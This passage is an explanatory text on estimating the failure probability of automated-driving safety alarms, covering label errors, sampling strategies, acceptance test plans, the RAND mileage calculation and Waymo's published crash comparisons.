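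Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might never have happened, and that some harmless simulations might have been real collisions if the other driver had been distracted. The third step can only lower the collision count, because they applied the behaviour models only to cases where they had already found an overlap. Their models give a single response to each situation, and they suggest using probabilities instead. An assessor could at least rerun each case with a quick and a slow response from the other driver. If the label changes, it depends on the model, and a cautious assessor would count the decision as a failure.

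### Six decisions from a synthetic log

Salako and Muhammad illustrate the result with an invented log of a monitor that either allows a proposed action or intervenes. The log includes these six consecutive decisions.

| Decision | Car's speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Output | Right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | 14.9 | 24.6 | 7.4 | Allow | Allow | Correct |
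| 418 | 15.1 | 23.9 | 7.6 | Intervene | Intervene | Correct |
| 419 | 14.9 | 23.1 | 7.5 | Intervene | Intervene | Correct |
| 420 | 14.8 | 22.4 | 7.3 | Intervene | Allow | False alarm |
| 421 | 14.6 | 21.6 | 7.1 | Allow | Allow | Correct |
| 422 | 14.5 | 20.9 | 7.3 | Allow | Intervene | Missed alarm |

The assessment covers speeds of 10 to 15 m/s, so it excludes decision 418, although that decision was correct. The monitor intervened for decisions 418, 419 and 420, so their right answers come from counterfactual reconstruction. The right answers for the other three decisions come from what the car later recorded.

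The paper doesn't state the rule behind the right answers, but all six are consistent with intervening when the car would have to reduce its closing speed at more than 1.2 m/s² to avoid contact. This deceleration is the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap. It is 1.19 m/s² for decision 420 and 1.27 m/s² for decision 422, so both failures are close to the threshold. Under RSS with the parameters of our worked example, the safe distance would be 34 to 37 m in every row, if the object is a car ahead. An alarm would then be right in all six cases, and the log would contain three missed alarms and no false ones.

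The gap shrinks by about 0.7 m per row, so the decisions are roughly a tenth of a second apart. The monitor therefore intervened almost immediately after decision 417. The label for 417 is sound only if the rule requires no more than that brief period of driving without intervention.

The complete log contains 50,000 decisions within the chosen conditions. Adjudication finds two false alarms, two missed alarms and 49,996 correct answers.

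### Error rates per decision and per danger

Two missed alarms in 50,000 decisions is an unconditional rate of 1 in 25,000, since it counts all decisions. The conditional rate counts only decisions that called for an alarm, and it equals the unconditional rate divided by the share of decisions that called for one. If 1% of the decisions in the log called for an alarm, there were 500 of them, and the monitor missed 1 in 250. At the same 1%, an unconditional rate of 1 in 100,000 would be a conditional rate of 1 in 1,000.

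Converting rates to counts can also show that one kind of error is much more common than the other, even when their rates are similar. At its best setting, the monitor that Farid and colleagues tested missed 7.9% of the dangerous stretches and raised false alarms on 8.4% of the harmless ones. Only 3.5% of the stretches were dangerous, about 90 in all, so the monitor missed about 7 dangerous stretches and raised about 208 false alarms.

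Drivers experience another rate, the share of alarms that are false. About 740 of the Safety Pilot's forward-collision alerts, or two thirds, were false. If each of the 792 million records counts as a decision, that is only about one false alert per million decisions.

Conditional rates also rest on less evidence. If 1% of our alarm's 100,000 checked decisions call for an alarm, the assessor learns about missed dangers from only 1,000 decisions. These may come from far fewer encounters, because a three-second encounter at ten decisions a second produces 30 decisions. The alarm could miss the first of these and sound a tenth of a second late, or miss all 30 and give no warning. The log should therefore show which decisions belong to the same encounter, so that the assessor can also count the encounters in which no alarm came in time.

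### Wrong labels

Salako and Muhammad assume that the adjudication is credible and do not model uncertainty in the labels. Their log contains four failures in 50,000 decisions, and one labelling error in every 10,000 decisions would add about five more failures.

Real labels are often worse than that. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) presents a tool that ranks likely labelling errors for a person to check. In a public driving dataset from Lyft, the researchers found errors in 32 of 46 scenes. Some vehicles had no label, and many of the errors involved clearly visible objects close to the car. Each scene has many labels, so these figures don't give an error rate per label.

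Suppose our alarm fails once in 100,000 decisions, and the reviewer mislabels 1 decision in 1,000 at random. Among 100,000 checked decisions, the assessor can expect one real failure and about 100 correct decisions that look like failures. The apparent failure rate is then about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times too high. The assessor can remove most of the false failures by carefully rechecking only the hundred or so decisions on which the reviewer and the alarm disagree.

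That second look can't find failures where the reviewer made the same mistake as the alarm. For example, low sun can hide a pedestrian from both the alarm's camera and a reviewer who watches the same video. Such shared mistakes would be rare if labelling errors were random, but *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), which sorts annotation errors in the car industry into 18 types, concludes that they are systemic. If reviewers overlook half of the dangers that the alarm missed, the recorded missed-alarm rate will be half the true one. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) also warns that poor labels can make an evaluation overestimate or underestimate a network's performance, and calls perfect labelling "an elusive goal".

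With double review, two people label every decision separately and a third settles disagreements. If each of the two errs once in 1,000 decisions, independently of the other, both err on about one decision in a million, and the third reviewer has to settle about 200 disagreements in 100,000 decisions. But if a tenth of each reviewer's errors are shared, because both saw the same glare, about 10 wrong labels remain in 100,000. Double review also takes twice the work, so if reviewers only have time to label 100,000 decisions once, they can double-review only 50,000.

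An audit sample takes less work. The assessor picks decisions at random from those where the reviewer and the alarm agreed, and has experts relabel them using better evidence, such as lidar. If 2,000 audited decisions contain no wrong label, the assessor can say with 95% classical confidence that fewer than about 1.5 in 1,000 labels are wrong. Up to about 150 failures could still be hidden in 100,000 decisions. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the experts would have to audit about 30,000 decisions without finding an error, as many as it would take to show the same bound for the alarm itself.

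The audit is more efficient if it concentrates on decisions where a wrong label is likely. If 2% of decisions have a gap within a few metres of the line, the experts can relabel all 2,000 of them. They should also check scenes with glare or blocked views, where a road user could be missing from the record.

Reviewers will be unable to judge some decisions. Nodine and colleagues left out thirteen forward-collision alerts because something blocked the video. Such omissions hardly matter when two thirds of alerts are false, but in a test of 100,000 decisions, ten that can't be judged could add 1 in 10,000 to the failure rate. The cautious choice is to count them as failures, because whatever blocked the reviewer's view may also have blocked the alarm's sensors.

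## Choosing tests when the number is fixed

A few weeks of driving logs contain far more decisions than the 100,000 that our assessor can check. Choosing which ones to check carefully makes the estimate of the failure probability more precise, while a poor selection can produce an estimate that barely reflects how often the alarm fails in use.

To compare the options, suppose the developers extend the alarm's operational design domain to wet nights. Dry daytime makes up 95% of use, and the alarm gets one decision in 10,000 wrong there. Wet nights make up the other 5%, and the alarm gets one decision in 100 wrong there. The failure probability is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595, or about 6 in 10,000. The assessor has to estimate this figure.

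### Random sampling

The simplest method is to pick decisions at random from a log that reflects the operational profile. If k of the n checked decisions are wrong, the estimate is k/n. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For our alarm this is 0.000077, so an estimate between 0.00044 and 0.00075 would not be surprising.

The assessor can sample randomly without knowing where the alarm fails most often, but each situation must occur as often in the log as it does in use. If the test cars aren't driven on wet nights, the estimate will be about 0.0001, a sixth of the true value, however many decisions the assessor checks.

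It also wastes checks on conditions where failures are rare. About 95,000 of the checked decisions would come from dry daytime and contain around 10 failures, while the 5,000 from wet nights would contain around 50.

### Equal numbers from every class

Testers often divide driving into classes of scenarios and run the same number of tests in each, so that rare conditions get enough tests. With 50,000 decisions from each of our two classes, the assessor would expect 5 failures in dry daytime and 500 on wet nights. That is 505 failures in 100,000 decisions, a rate of 0.00505, which is more than eight times the true failure probability.

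In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) illustrates the same mistake with an image classifier that correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester measures 94% accuracy on 900 cats and 100 dogs, while another measures 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the classifier's accuracy there is 90.7%. Either tester could have found this figure by weighting the separate results for cats and dogs by that ratio.

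The weighted estimate multiplies the failure rate found in each class by that class's share of use and adds up the results. For our alarm, running the same number of tests in each class and using the correct weights gives a standard error of 0.000048, much lower than with random sampling. But this improvement depends on how the testers divide use into classes. If dry daytime were one of ten classes, it would get only 10,000 tests, and the uncertainty about its failure rate alone would produce a standard error of 0.000095.

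### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling uses the same weighted estimate but lets the assessor choose how many tests each class gets. A class with a share W of use, an error rate p and n tests contributes W² × p(1 − p)/n to the squared standard error. The total is smallest when the number of tests in each class is proportional to W × √(p(1 − p)) (Neyman allocation). This product is 0.95 × 0.0100 = 0.0095 for dry daytime and 0.05 × 0.0995 = 0.0050 for wet nights, so wet nights should get about 34% of the tests.

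| Dry-daytime decisions | Wet-night decisions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 95,000 (proportional to use) | 5,000 | 0.000077 |
| 66,000 (Neyman allocation) | 34,000 | 0.000046 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.000048 |
| 20,000 | 80,000 | 0.000069 |
| 10,000 | 90,000 | 0.000096 |

Proportional sampling would need about 280,000 decisions to match the precision of the best allocation. The assessor doesn't have to use exactly 34%, since an equal split is almost as precise.

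The calculation uses the error rates that the test is supposed to measure, so the assessor has to guess them or estimate them from a small pilot. A wrong guess doesn't bias the estimate, but it can eliminate the gain in precision. If the alarm's error rate on wet nights turned out to be 0.001 instead of 0.01, the 34% allocation would give a standard error of 0.000038, the same as random sampling.

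An error in the 5% share is more serious. Suppose wet nights make up 10% of use. The true failure probability is then 0.00109, but the assessor weights the wet-night results by 5% and gets about 0.000595, little more than half the true value. The reported standard error remains 0.000046, so the assessor can't detect the mistake from the results, and more tests would only make the wrong figure more precise. Each percentage point of error in the share shifts the estimate by about 0.0001, or two standard errors.

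The log's tags for weather and time of day are enough to measure the share without adjudication. About 47,500 independent moments would determine it to within about 0.1 percentage points. But those moments must come from many different nights in all seasons, because rain lasts for hours and affects thousands of decisions in a row.

*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to allocate tests without guessing error rates. After t tests of a class without a failure, the method estimates the class's failure probability as 1/(2 + t), which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely before testing. It weights this estimate by the class's share of use and the severity of an accident, then distributes a fixed number of tests to minimize the sum across classes. For our alarm, this would give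 wet nights about 19% of the tests, or 31% if a failure there did four times as much harm. When monitoring shows that the operational profile has changed, the calculation is repeated to decide where to add tests.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends this idea from classes to individual situations. The assessor draws situations from a "proposal" distribution q, which favours situations where failure is likely, instead of from the operational profile p. A failure in situation x then counts as p(x)/q(x) failures, and the estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests. Our stratified example is a simple case. Wet nights get 34% of the tests but make up 5% of use, so each failure there counts as 0.05/0.34, or about 0.15 of a failure. Each dry-daytime failure counts as about 1.44 failures.

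The method is most common in simulation, where the tester controls what happens. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), plain random simulation of a car crossing an intersection took three weeks and about 800 million runs to produce roughly 5,000 failures.

In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) trained a neural network to choose disturbances, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in the measured speed, according to the current state of the simulation. They tested it on four problems with failure probabilities between 2 and 7 in 100,000. Each method was given ten trials of 50,000 simulations, and the reference value came from 10 million random simulations. The table gives the average size of the error as a percentage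 of that value. The cross-entropy method is an older form of importance sampling that ignores the current state.

| Problem | Random simulation | Cross-entropy method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian crossing | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| Fighter jet avoiding the ground | 74% | 113% | 9% |

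The pendulum shows how importance sampling can mislead. It can fall to the left or to the right, but the cross-entropy method learned to produce falls in only one direction. Its estimates were about half the true value and varied very little between trials, so an assessor who judged them by their consistency would have trusted them. The estimate is unbiased in theory as long as the proposal gives every possible failure some chance of selection, but if that chance is tiny, 50,000 runs will probably miss the failure.

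A proposal designed for one vehicle may also work badly for another. Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024), in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, repeated a published importance-sampling test of driving software 100 times and got 100 different risk estimates. Some variation is normal, since random sampling also gives a different answer each time. The amount of testing is a bigger problem for an assessor with a fixed number of runs, because nobody could have predicted it. The test ends when the estimate appears precise enough, and the largest number of runs this took ranged from about 4,000 to nearly 90,000, depending on the software. Capito and colleagues also point out that apparent precision is necessary for a good estimate but doesn't guarantee one.

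Recent work has made the method more efficient without removing this risk. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) first learns which starting states lead to failure, then concentrates the samples there. Its examples include adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead. Taking ten times as many samples reduced the error of its estimate about tenfold, compared with about threefold for ordinary random sampling. In an example with a small drone, however, the region of starting states it learned left out some real failures.

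### Using the alarm's own score

For recorded decisions, the assessor can't create new situations but can favour those in which the network's uncertainty was high. Suppose the log contains N decisions and the assessor picks each one with a probability π that increases with that uncertainty. Each failure then counts as 1/(N × π), which is again the operational probability divided by the selection probability.

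This requires a score that is related to failure. If the network is confident about a decision but wrong, that decision is unlikely to be selected and has a large weight if it is. A failure with a hundredth of the average chance of selection counts as 100 failures. In a test of 100,000 decisions, selecting one such failure adds 0.001 to the estimate, which is more than the alarm's entire failure probability.

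In *DeepSample*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) compared eight sampling methods on nine image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles. They ran each method 30 times with budgets of 50 to 800 labelled images, totalling 33,000 runs. They guided the selection with signals such as the network's confidence and how unusual its internal activity was.

Most of the methods estimated accuracy about equally well. Stratified sampling was the most dependable. It was among the three most precise methods in 22 of 24 comparisons, compared with 12 for simple random sampling. Simple random sampling was the most stable as the budget grew. One method, which first picked a group of images by the network's confidence and then an image within the group, sometimes gave very inaccurate estimates because the network had failed on images where its confidence was high.

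The methods differed much more in how many failures they found. With 200 images of handwritten digits, random sampling found about 15 errors on average, and picking images by low confidence found about 70. An adaptive method called DeepEST, which uses the images already chosen to select the next ones, found about 80, but its accuracy estimates were among the worst.

Adaptive methods need an estimator that accounts for the changing selection probabilities. At each step, DeepEST picks an image with some probability q and estimates the total number of failures in the dataset. This estimate is the number of failures already found, plus 1/q if the new image is also a failure. DeepEST averages these estimates over all steps. Some of its picks are purely random, so every image keeps some chance of selection.

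Without such a safeguard, an adaptive method can stop testing a class too early. If the assessor checks 1,000 of our alarm's dry-daytime decisions, there is a 90% chance of finding no failure. In that case the observed variance is zero, and a rule that assigns tests to the class with the most variance would never return to dry daytime. The final estimate would leave out 16% of the failure probability.

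The classifiers in DeepSample were wrong on 5% to 43% of images, so even small test budgets found many failures. With our alarm, 800 decisions would more often than not contain no failures. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) tried 13 selection strategies on 17 models that classify program code and found that only some of the earlier results for images held. Signals of a model's uncertainty still helped to find failures early, but signals based on its internal representation were more robust for estimating accuracy, and performance varied substantially between tasks and models. An assessor should therefore try a method on decisions that reviewers have already adjudicated before committing the test budget to it.

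### Finding faults and estimating risk

Developers also test to find and fix faults. For this purpose they can choose any tests they like, regardless of the operational profile. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two search methods found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where random simulation had found none. Developers can learn from these failures what to repair, but as with Prebet and colleagues' counterexample regions, the number found is not a failure rate.

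The same applies to rules for when to stop looking for faults. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stops labelling when the rate of finding new faults falls below the cost of a label divided by the value of a fault. In the paper's experiments, this rule found 65% to 84% of the faults with 9% to 31% of the labelling budget. It is a sensible way for developers to save money, but it puts no limit on the risk that remains.

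Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that the testing method that finds the most faults doesn't necessarily leave the safest system, because faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing a hundred of these may improve safety less than repairing one that causes a failure every five years.

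They compare two approaches with a simple model. Mile-based testing takes scenarios as they arise during driving, so the model treats it as random sampling from the operational profile. Scenario-based testing divides the operational design domain into classes and tests each one deliberately. In the model, the system has a single fault that causes a failure in a fraction q of operational scenarios. If a test reveals the fault, the developers remove it completely without introducing another.

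After t mile-based tests, the chance that the fault remains is (1 − q)ᵗ, so the expected failure probability is q × (1 − q)ᵗ. In scenario-based testing, let dᵢ be the chance that one test in class i reveals the fault, and tᵢ the number of tests in that class. The expected failure probability is then q times the product of (1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ over all classes.

In one case, the fault is spread evenly over all the classes, as a general perception error might be, and every deliberately chosen test has the same chance d of revealing it. Scenario-based testing then leaves a safer system than random sampling only if d is greater than q, which happens if the testers are good at choosing difficult situations. If they concentrate on situations that look dangerous but rarely trigger the fault, random sampling would work better.

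In the other case, the fault lies within a single class, and the testers divide their tests equally among the classes. Suppose the fault affects 1 scenario in 100,000, and the testers can run 100,000 scenarios, either chosen at random or with 5,000 from each of 20 classes.

| Class containing the fault | Chance that mile-based testing misses it | Chance that scenario-based testing misses it |
|---|---|---|
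| 1% of use | 37% | 0.7% |
| 50% of use | 37% | 90% |

Scenario-based testing gives the rare class five times as many tests as random sampling would, and the common class only a tenth as many. With n classes, those that make up less than 1/n of use, here 5%, get more tests than under random sampling, and those above that share get fewer. The developers don't know which class contains the fault, so they can't tell from the model alone which approach to choose. Real systems also have many faults, and a repair can introduce new ones.

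### When simulated tests may count

Simulated tests cost less to run than road tests, so an assessor may want to add them. Simulated tests can support a claim about reliability on the road only if their situations follow the operational profile, or are weighted to correct for the difference, and if the system fails in the simulator about as often as it would on the road.

Zhao and colleagues propose a check for the failure rates. It requires 95% confidence that the simulated and road estimates differ by less than a stated tolerance. In their example, a failure is a near miss and the tolerance is 0.02. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 0.034, and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios, a rate of 0.0225. The difference is 0.0115, with a standard error of 0.0088. Under a normal approximation, the probability that the two estimates differ by less than 0.02 is 0.83,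 so the simulator fails the check.

The testers in the example then double the number of simulated scenarios and find 102 near misses in 4,000. The probability rises to 0.91, which is still too low. They then improve the simulator, get 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios, and just pass. More simulation alone would not have been enough to pass with the original simulator, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios. Even unlimited simulated runs with a near-miss rate of 0.0225 would give a probability of only about 0.85.

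After passing the check, the testers run 50,000 simulated scenarios and estimate a near-miss rate of 0.0283, give or take 0.0015. That margin applies only to the simulator. The tolerance of 0.02 is more than ten times as large, so the testers can't claim the same precision for the road.

The check is weakest when failures are rare, which is when an assessor most needs it. Suppose the system fails in 1 of every 1,000 road scenarios because of glare, and the simulator doesn't reproduce glare. There is a 61% chance that 500 road scenarios contain no failure. If they contain none, the two estimates agree perfectly, because the simulator shows no failures either. The normal approximation also fails with so few failures, and a tolerance of 0.02 is far too wide for a claim about a failure probability of 1 in 10,000.

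Zhao and colleagues treat a failed check as good evidence that something is wrong with the simulator or the road sample, but they don't treat a pass as proof that the simulator is accurate. To establish accuracy, the assessor also needs evidence about the simulator's physical models and the quality of its development. They leave to future work a method for combining this evidence with rare failures. They also warn that failure rates can match even when the failures differ, and that a danger missing from the simulator matters much more than a simulated failure that never happens on the road.

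### Plans fixed before the test

An acceptance plan sets in advance how many decisions the assessor will check and the most failures the alarm can have and still pass. Any plan has a consumer's risk, which is the chance of accepting a bad system, and a producer's risk, which is the chance of rejecting a good one.

Suppose a bad alarm is one that fails once in 10,000 decisions. The table compares three plans, all with randomly sampled decisions.

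| Plan | Accepts an alarm that fails once in 10,000 | Rejects one that fails once in 20,000 | Rejects one that fails once in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 decisions, no failures allowed | 5% | 78% | 45% |
| 100,000 decisions, up to 4 failures | 3% | 56% | 5% |
| 315,000 decisions, up to 22 failures | 5% | 5% | Below 0.1% |

A plan that allows no failures is popular because it requires the fewest tests for a given consumer's risk, but it rejects nearly half of the alarms that are five times better than required. If the assessor uses all 100,000 decisions, they can allow four failures and reject only about 5% of those alarms. Even then, an alarm twice as good as required is rejected more often than it is accepted. To limit both the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting such an alarm to 5%, the assessor needs about 315,000 decisions, according to a sample-size formula that Wiesbrock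 recommends. A developer limited to 100,000 decisions should therefore aim for a failure probability well below the required one.

Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed similar plans for whole vehicles, using two years of disengagement records from California and focusing on Waymo. They set the limit at 0.016 disengagements per vehicle per day, or about one every 13,000 miles. They kept the consumer's risk, which they defined as the posterior probability that a vehicle that has passed is worse than the limit, at or below 8.6%.

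The shortest plan allowed no disengagements, and a vehicle had only about a 25% chance of passing. The longest took 2,833 vehicle-days and allowed 50. It raised the chance of passing to over 90%, and cut the producer's risk from about 31% to below 2%. (Here the producer's risk is the chance that a rejected vehicle was actually good.)

However, 50 disengagements in 2,833 vehicle-days is a rate of 0.0176 per day, which is above the limit, so a fleet could pass even when its test result alone suggests it should fail. The plan allows this because it averages the consumer's risk over all passing results and starts from the earlier records. An assessor who doubts that those records apply to the present software should not use the plan.

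### Deciding as the results come in

Running a test to the end can be wasteful. If a plan allows four failures, the assessor can stop at the fifth because the alarm can no longer pass. Stopping then changes neither risk.

Stopping early to accept an alarm requires more care. Suppose the developers test it on 30,000 decisions and, if there is any failure, discard the result and try a second batch of 30,000, then a third. An alarm that fails once in 10,000 decisions has a 5% chance of passing each batch but a 14% chance of passing at least one. The final report might mention only the successful batch and claim 95% confidence.

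The assessor can allow an early pass if the plan includes it from the start. For example, the alarm might pass after 40,000 decisions if it has had no failures, or after 100,000 if it has had at most four. An alarm that fails once in 10,000 decisions has a 1.8% chance of meeting the early condition and a 2.9% chance of meeting the later one, so its total chance of passing is below 5%. An alarm that fails once in 100,000 has a 67% chance of passing early, which would save 60,000 checks.

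Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, calculate a policy of this kind for a manufacturer that decides every quarter how much to test. The manufacturer starts with a belief about the rate of hazardous events and updates it after each round. It receives a reward when the posterior confidence that the rate is below the limit reaches a set level, such as 95%, and a penalty for every hazardous event during testing. Morton and colleagues work backwards from the last quarter to find the best number of tests for every possible test record.

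A manufacturer with only one round left should normally stop if the observed rate is above the limit. To justify further testing at the 95% level, success would have to be worth at least 1,800 times the cost of a hazardous event. With several quarters left, continuing can make sense despite a poor record, especially if the manufacturer has run few tests so far or expects the system to improve. A patient manufacturer continues in more of these cases but runs fewer tests at a time.

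The policy serves the manufacturer's interests, so a regulator would still have to set the limit and the required confidence and decide which prior beliefs to accept. Morton and colleagues also mention a more conservative stopping rule by Littlewood and Wright, which requires a high probability that the system will complete a stated number of future tests without failure. A regulator could use this rule in place of the 95% condition.

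## What test results alone can show

If the assessor checks 100,000 randomly chosen decisions of our proximity alarm and finds no wrong answer, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about 0.00003. This bound is the failure probability p at which the chance of n decisions without a failure, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

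If the test produces failures, the bound is the value of p at which that many or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time.

| Failures in 100,000 decisions | Observed rate | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000030 |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.000047 |
| 2 | 0.00002 | 0.000063 |
| 4 | 0.00004 | 0.000092 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.000105 |
| 10 | 0.00010 | 0.000170 |

The claim in our example, a failure probability below 1 in 10,000, survives four failures but not five.

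When the assessor estimates the share of dangers for which the alarm fails to sound, n is the number of decisions that called for an alarm. If there were only 1,000 such decisions and the alarm sounded every time, the assessor could claim only that the alarm fails to sound for fewer than about 0.3% of dangers.

A system that makes no errors in testing can still fail many times in use. At ten decisions a second and 30 miles per hour, a failure probability of 0.00003 means one wrong answer about every 28 miles, or roughly once an hour. To show that the alarm makes less than one error in 10,000 miles, the assessor would have to check 36 million decisions without finding an error.

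### Littlewood and Strigini's limit

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this problem well known in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. One of their examples was the software that flies airliners, which was usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying for a single aircraft.

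A Bayesian assessor without strong prior evidence does no better. If every value of p is equally likely before the test, and the alarm then gets n decisions right in a row, the chance that it also gets the next m right is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 100,000 correct decisions, there is a 50% chance that the next 100,000 will all be correct, but only a 9% chance that the next million will be. Littlewood and Strigini give the rule of thumb that a system that has run for some time without failing has about an even chance of running for the same time again.

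Researchers have concluded that test results alone can't support claims far beyond the length of the test. An assessor who wants to claim more needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the developers built the system.

### The RAND calculation

The best-known application to cars is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND. In it, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to answer three questions about their safety. They used the 2013 rates for all US traffic as benchmarks, including 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

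| Question | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rate below the human rate, if the cars have no failures? | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What is the rate, to within 20%? | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Is the rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower? | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

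The top row comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to give about 275 million miles. In the second row, precision depends on the number of failures observed. Estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 failures, and at the human rate, 96 deaths would be expected over about 8.8 billion miles.

The third row compares a human rate H with a lower rate L for the cars. The required distance is L × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(H − L))². The number 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Without 0.842, the required distance would be 5 billion miles, but the test would miss the improvement half the time. With both numbers included, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles if the cars were only 5% safer than people.

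All of this assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that every mile counts equally and that the human rate is exactly known. Kalra and Paddock acknowledged that the last assumption is false. Many crashes go unreported, and the death rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles. Accounting for this uncertainty would require even more driving. They calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover 275 million miles in 12.5 years and 11 billion in about 500. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release, and recommended simulation, pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

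### Objections to the calculation

RAND's imagined fleet of 100 cars is now out of date. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance, reports that Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver in four metropolitan areas by the end of 2025. Six months later, Waymo reported about 263 million in the same areas. RAND's fleet would have needed more than four years to drive the difference. But RAND's argument about testing before release still holds, because these miles came after the decision to release the cars, since no one was at the wheel.

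The estimate of billions of miles also depends on the improvement over human drivers being small. If the cars' death rate is 80% below the human rate, the formula for the third question gives 177 million miles, which is too low because even a test with no deaths requires 275 million. The formula uses an approximation that fails when deaths are so few. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles with up to two deaths allowed, and cars this safe would have an 87% chance of passing. A fleet of Waymo's size could drive that far in a few years, so this objection succeeds when the improvement is large.

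RAND's use of deaths is also open to objection, because one crash can kill several people and deaths are therefore not independent events. Counting fatal crashes instead gives a rate of about 1.03 per 100 million miles for 2015 and raises the minimum from 275 to 291 million miles. RAND's rate of 190 crashes per 100 million miles needs a larger correction, because it counts a collision between two cars once, whereas a fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. Waymo gives the national figures for 2022 as 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the second rate lowers the minimum for crashes from 1.6 million miles to about 0.9 million.

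Developers can correct the software in every car after a crash, so some critics reject the assumption of a constant failure rate and reasonably expect the rate to fall over time. This expectation doesn't reduce the testing needed to show that the current rate is low. If each correction changes the system, many of the older miles were driven with software that is no longer in use.

Critics also object to using the average human death rate as the benchmark, because it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. If the benchmark were half that rate, the minimum test distance would double to 550 million miles without a death.

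### What Waymo's cars have driven

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares the number of crashes they had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and percentages. The intervals treat the human rate as exactly known, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes.

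| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. They are also consistent with earlier peer-reviewed work by Waymo's researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found no type of crash that the cars had at a significantly higher rate than human drivers.

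The reduction in injury crashes varies by type. Crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, from an expected 404 to 15, while rear-end crashes fell by only 48%, from an expected 169 to 88. Pedestrian crashes fell from 93 to 7, cyclist crashes from 65 to 9 and motorcycle crashes from 43 to 8.

A city's results can be much weaker evidence than they look if human drivers would have had few crashes there. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none in any of them. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles, so a fleet only as safe as they are would have a 15% chance of having none. In Austin, the expected number is 3.6 and the chance is 3%. In Los Angeles, the expected number is about 10 and the chance is less than 1 in 10,000, so the 100% figure is much stronger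 evidence there.

Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. According to the insurance paper, over 25.3 million miles Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with human-driven cars of recent model years, which have more safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Both differences were statistically significant. The research is not fully independent because Waymo worked on it with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

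### An independent count

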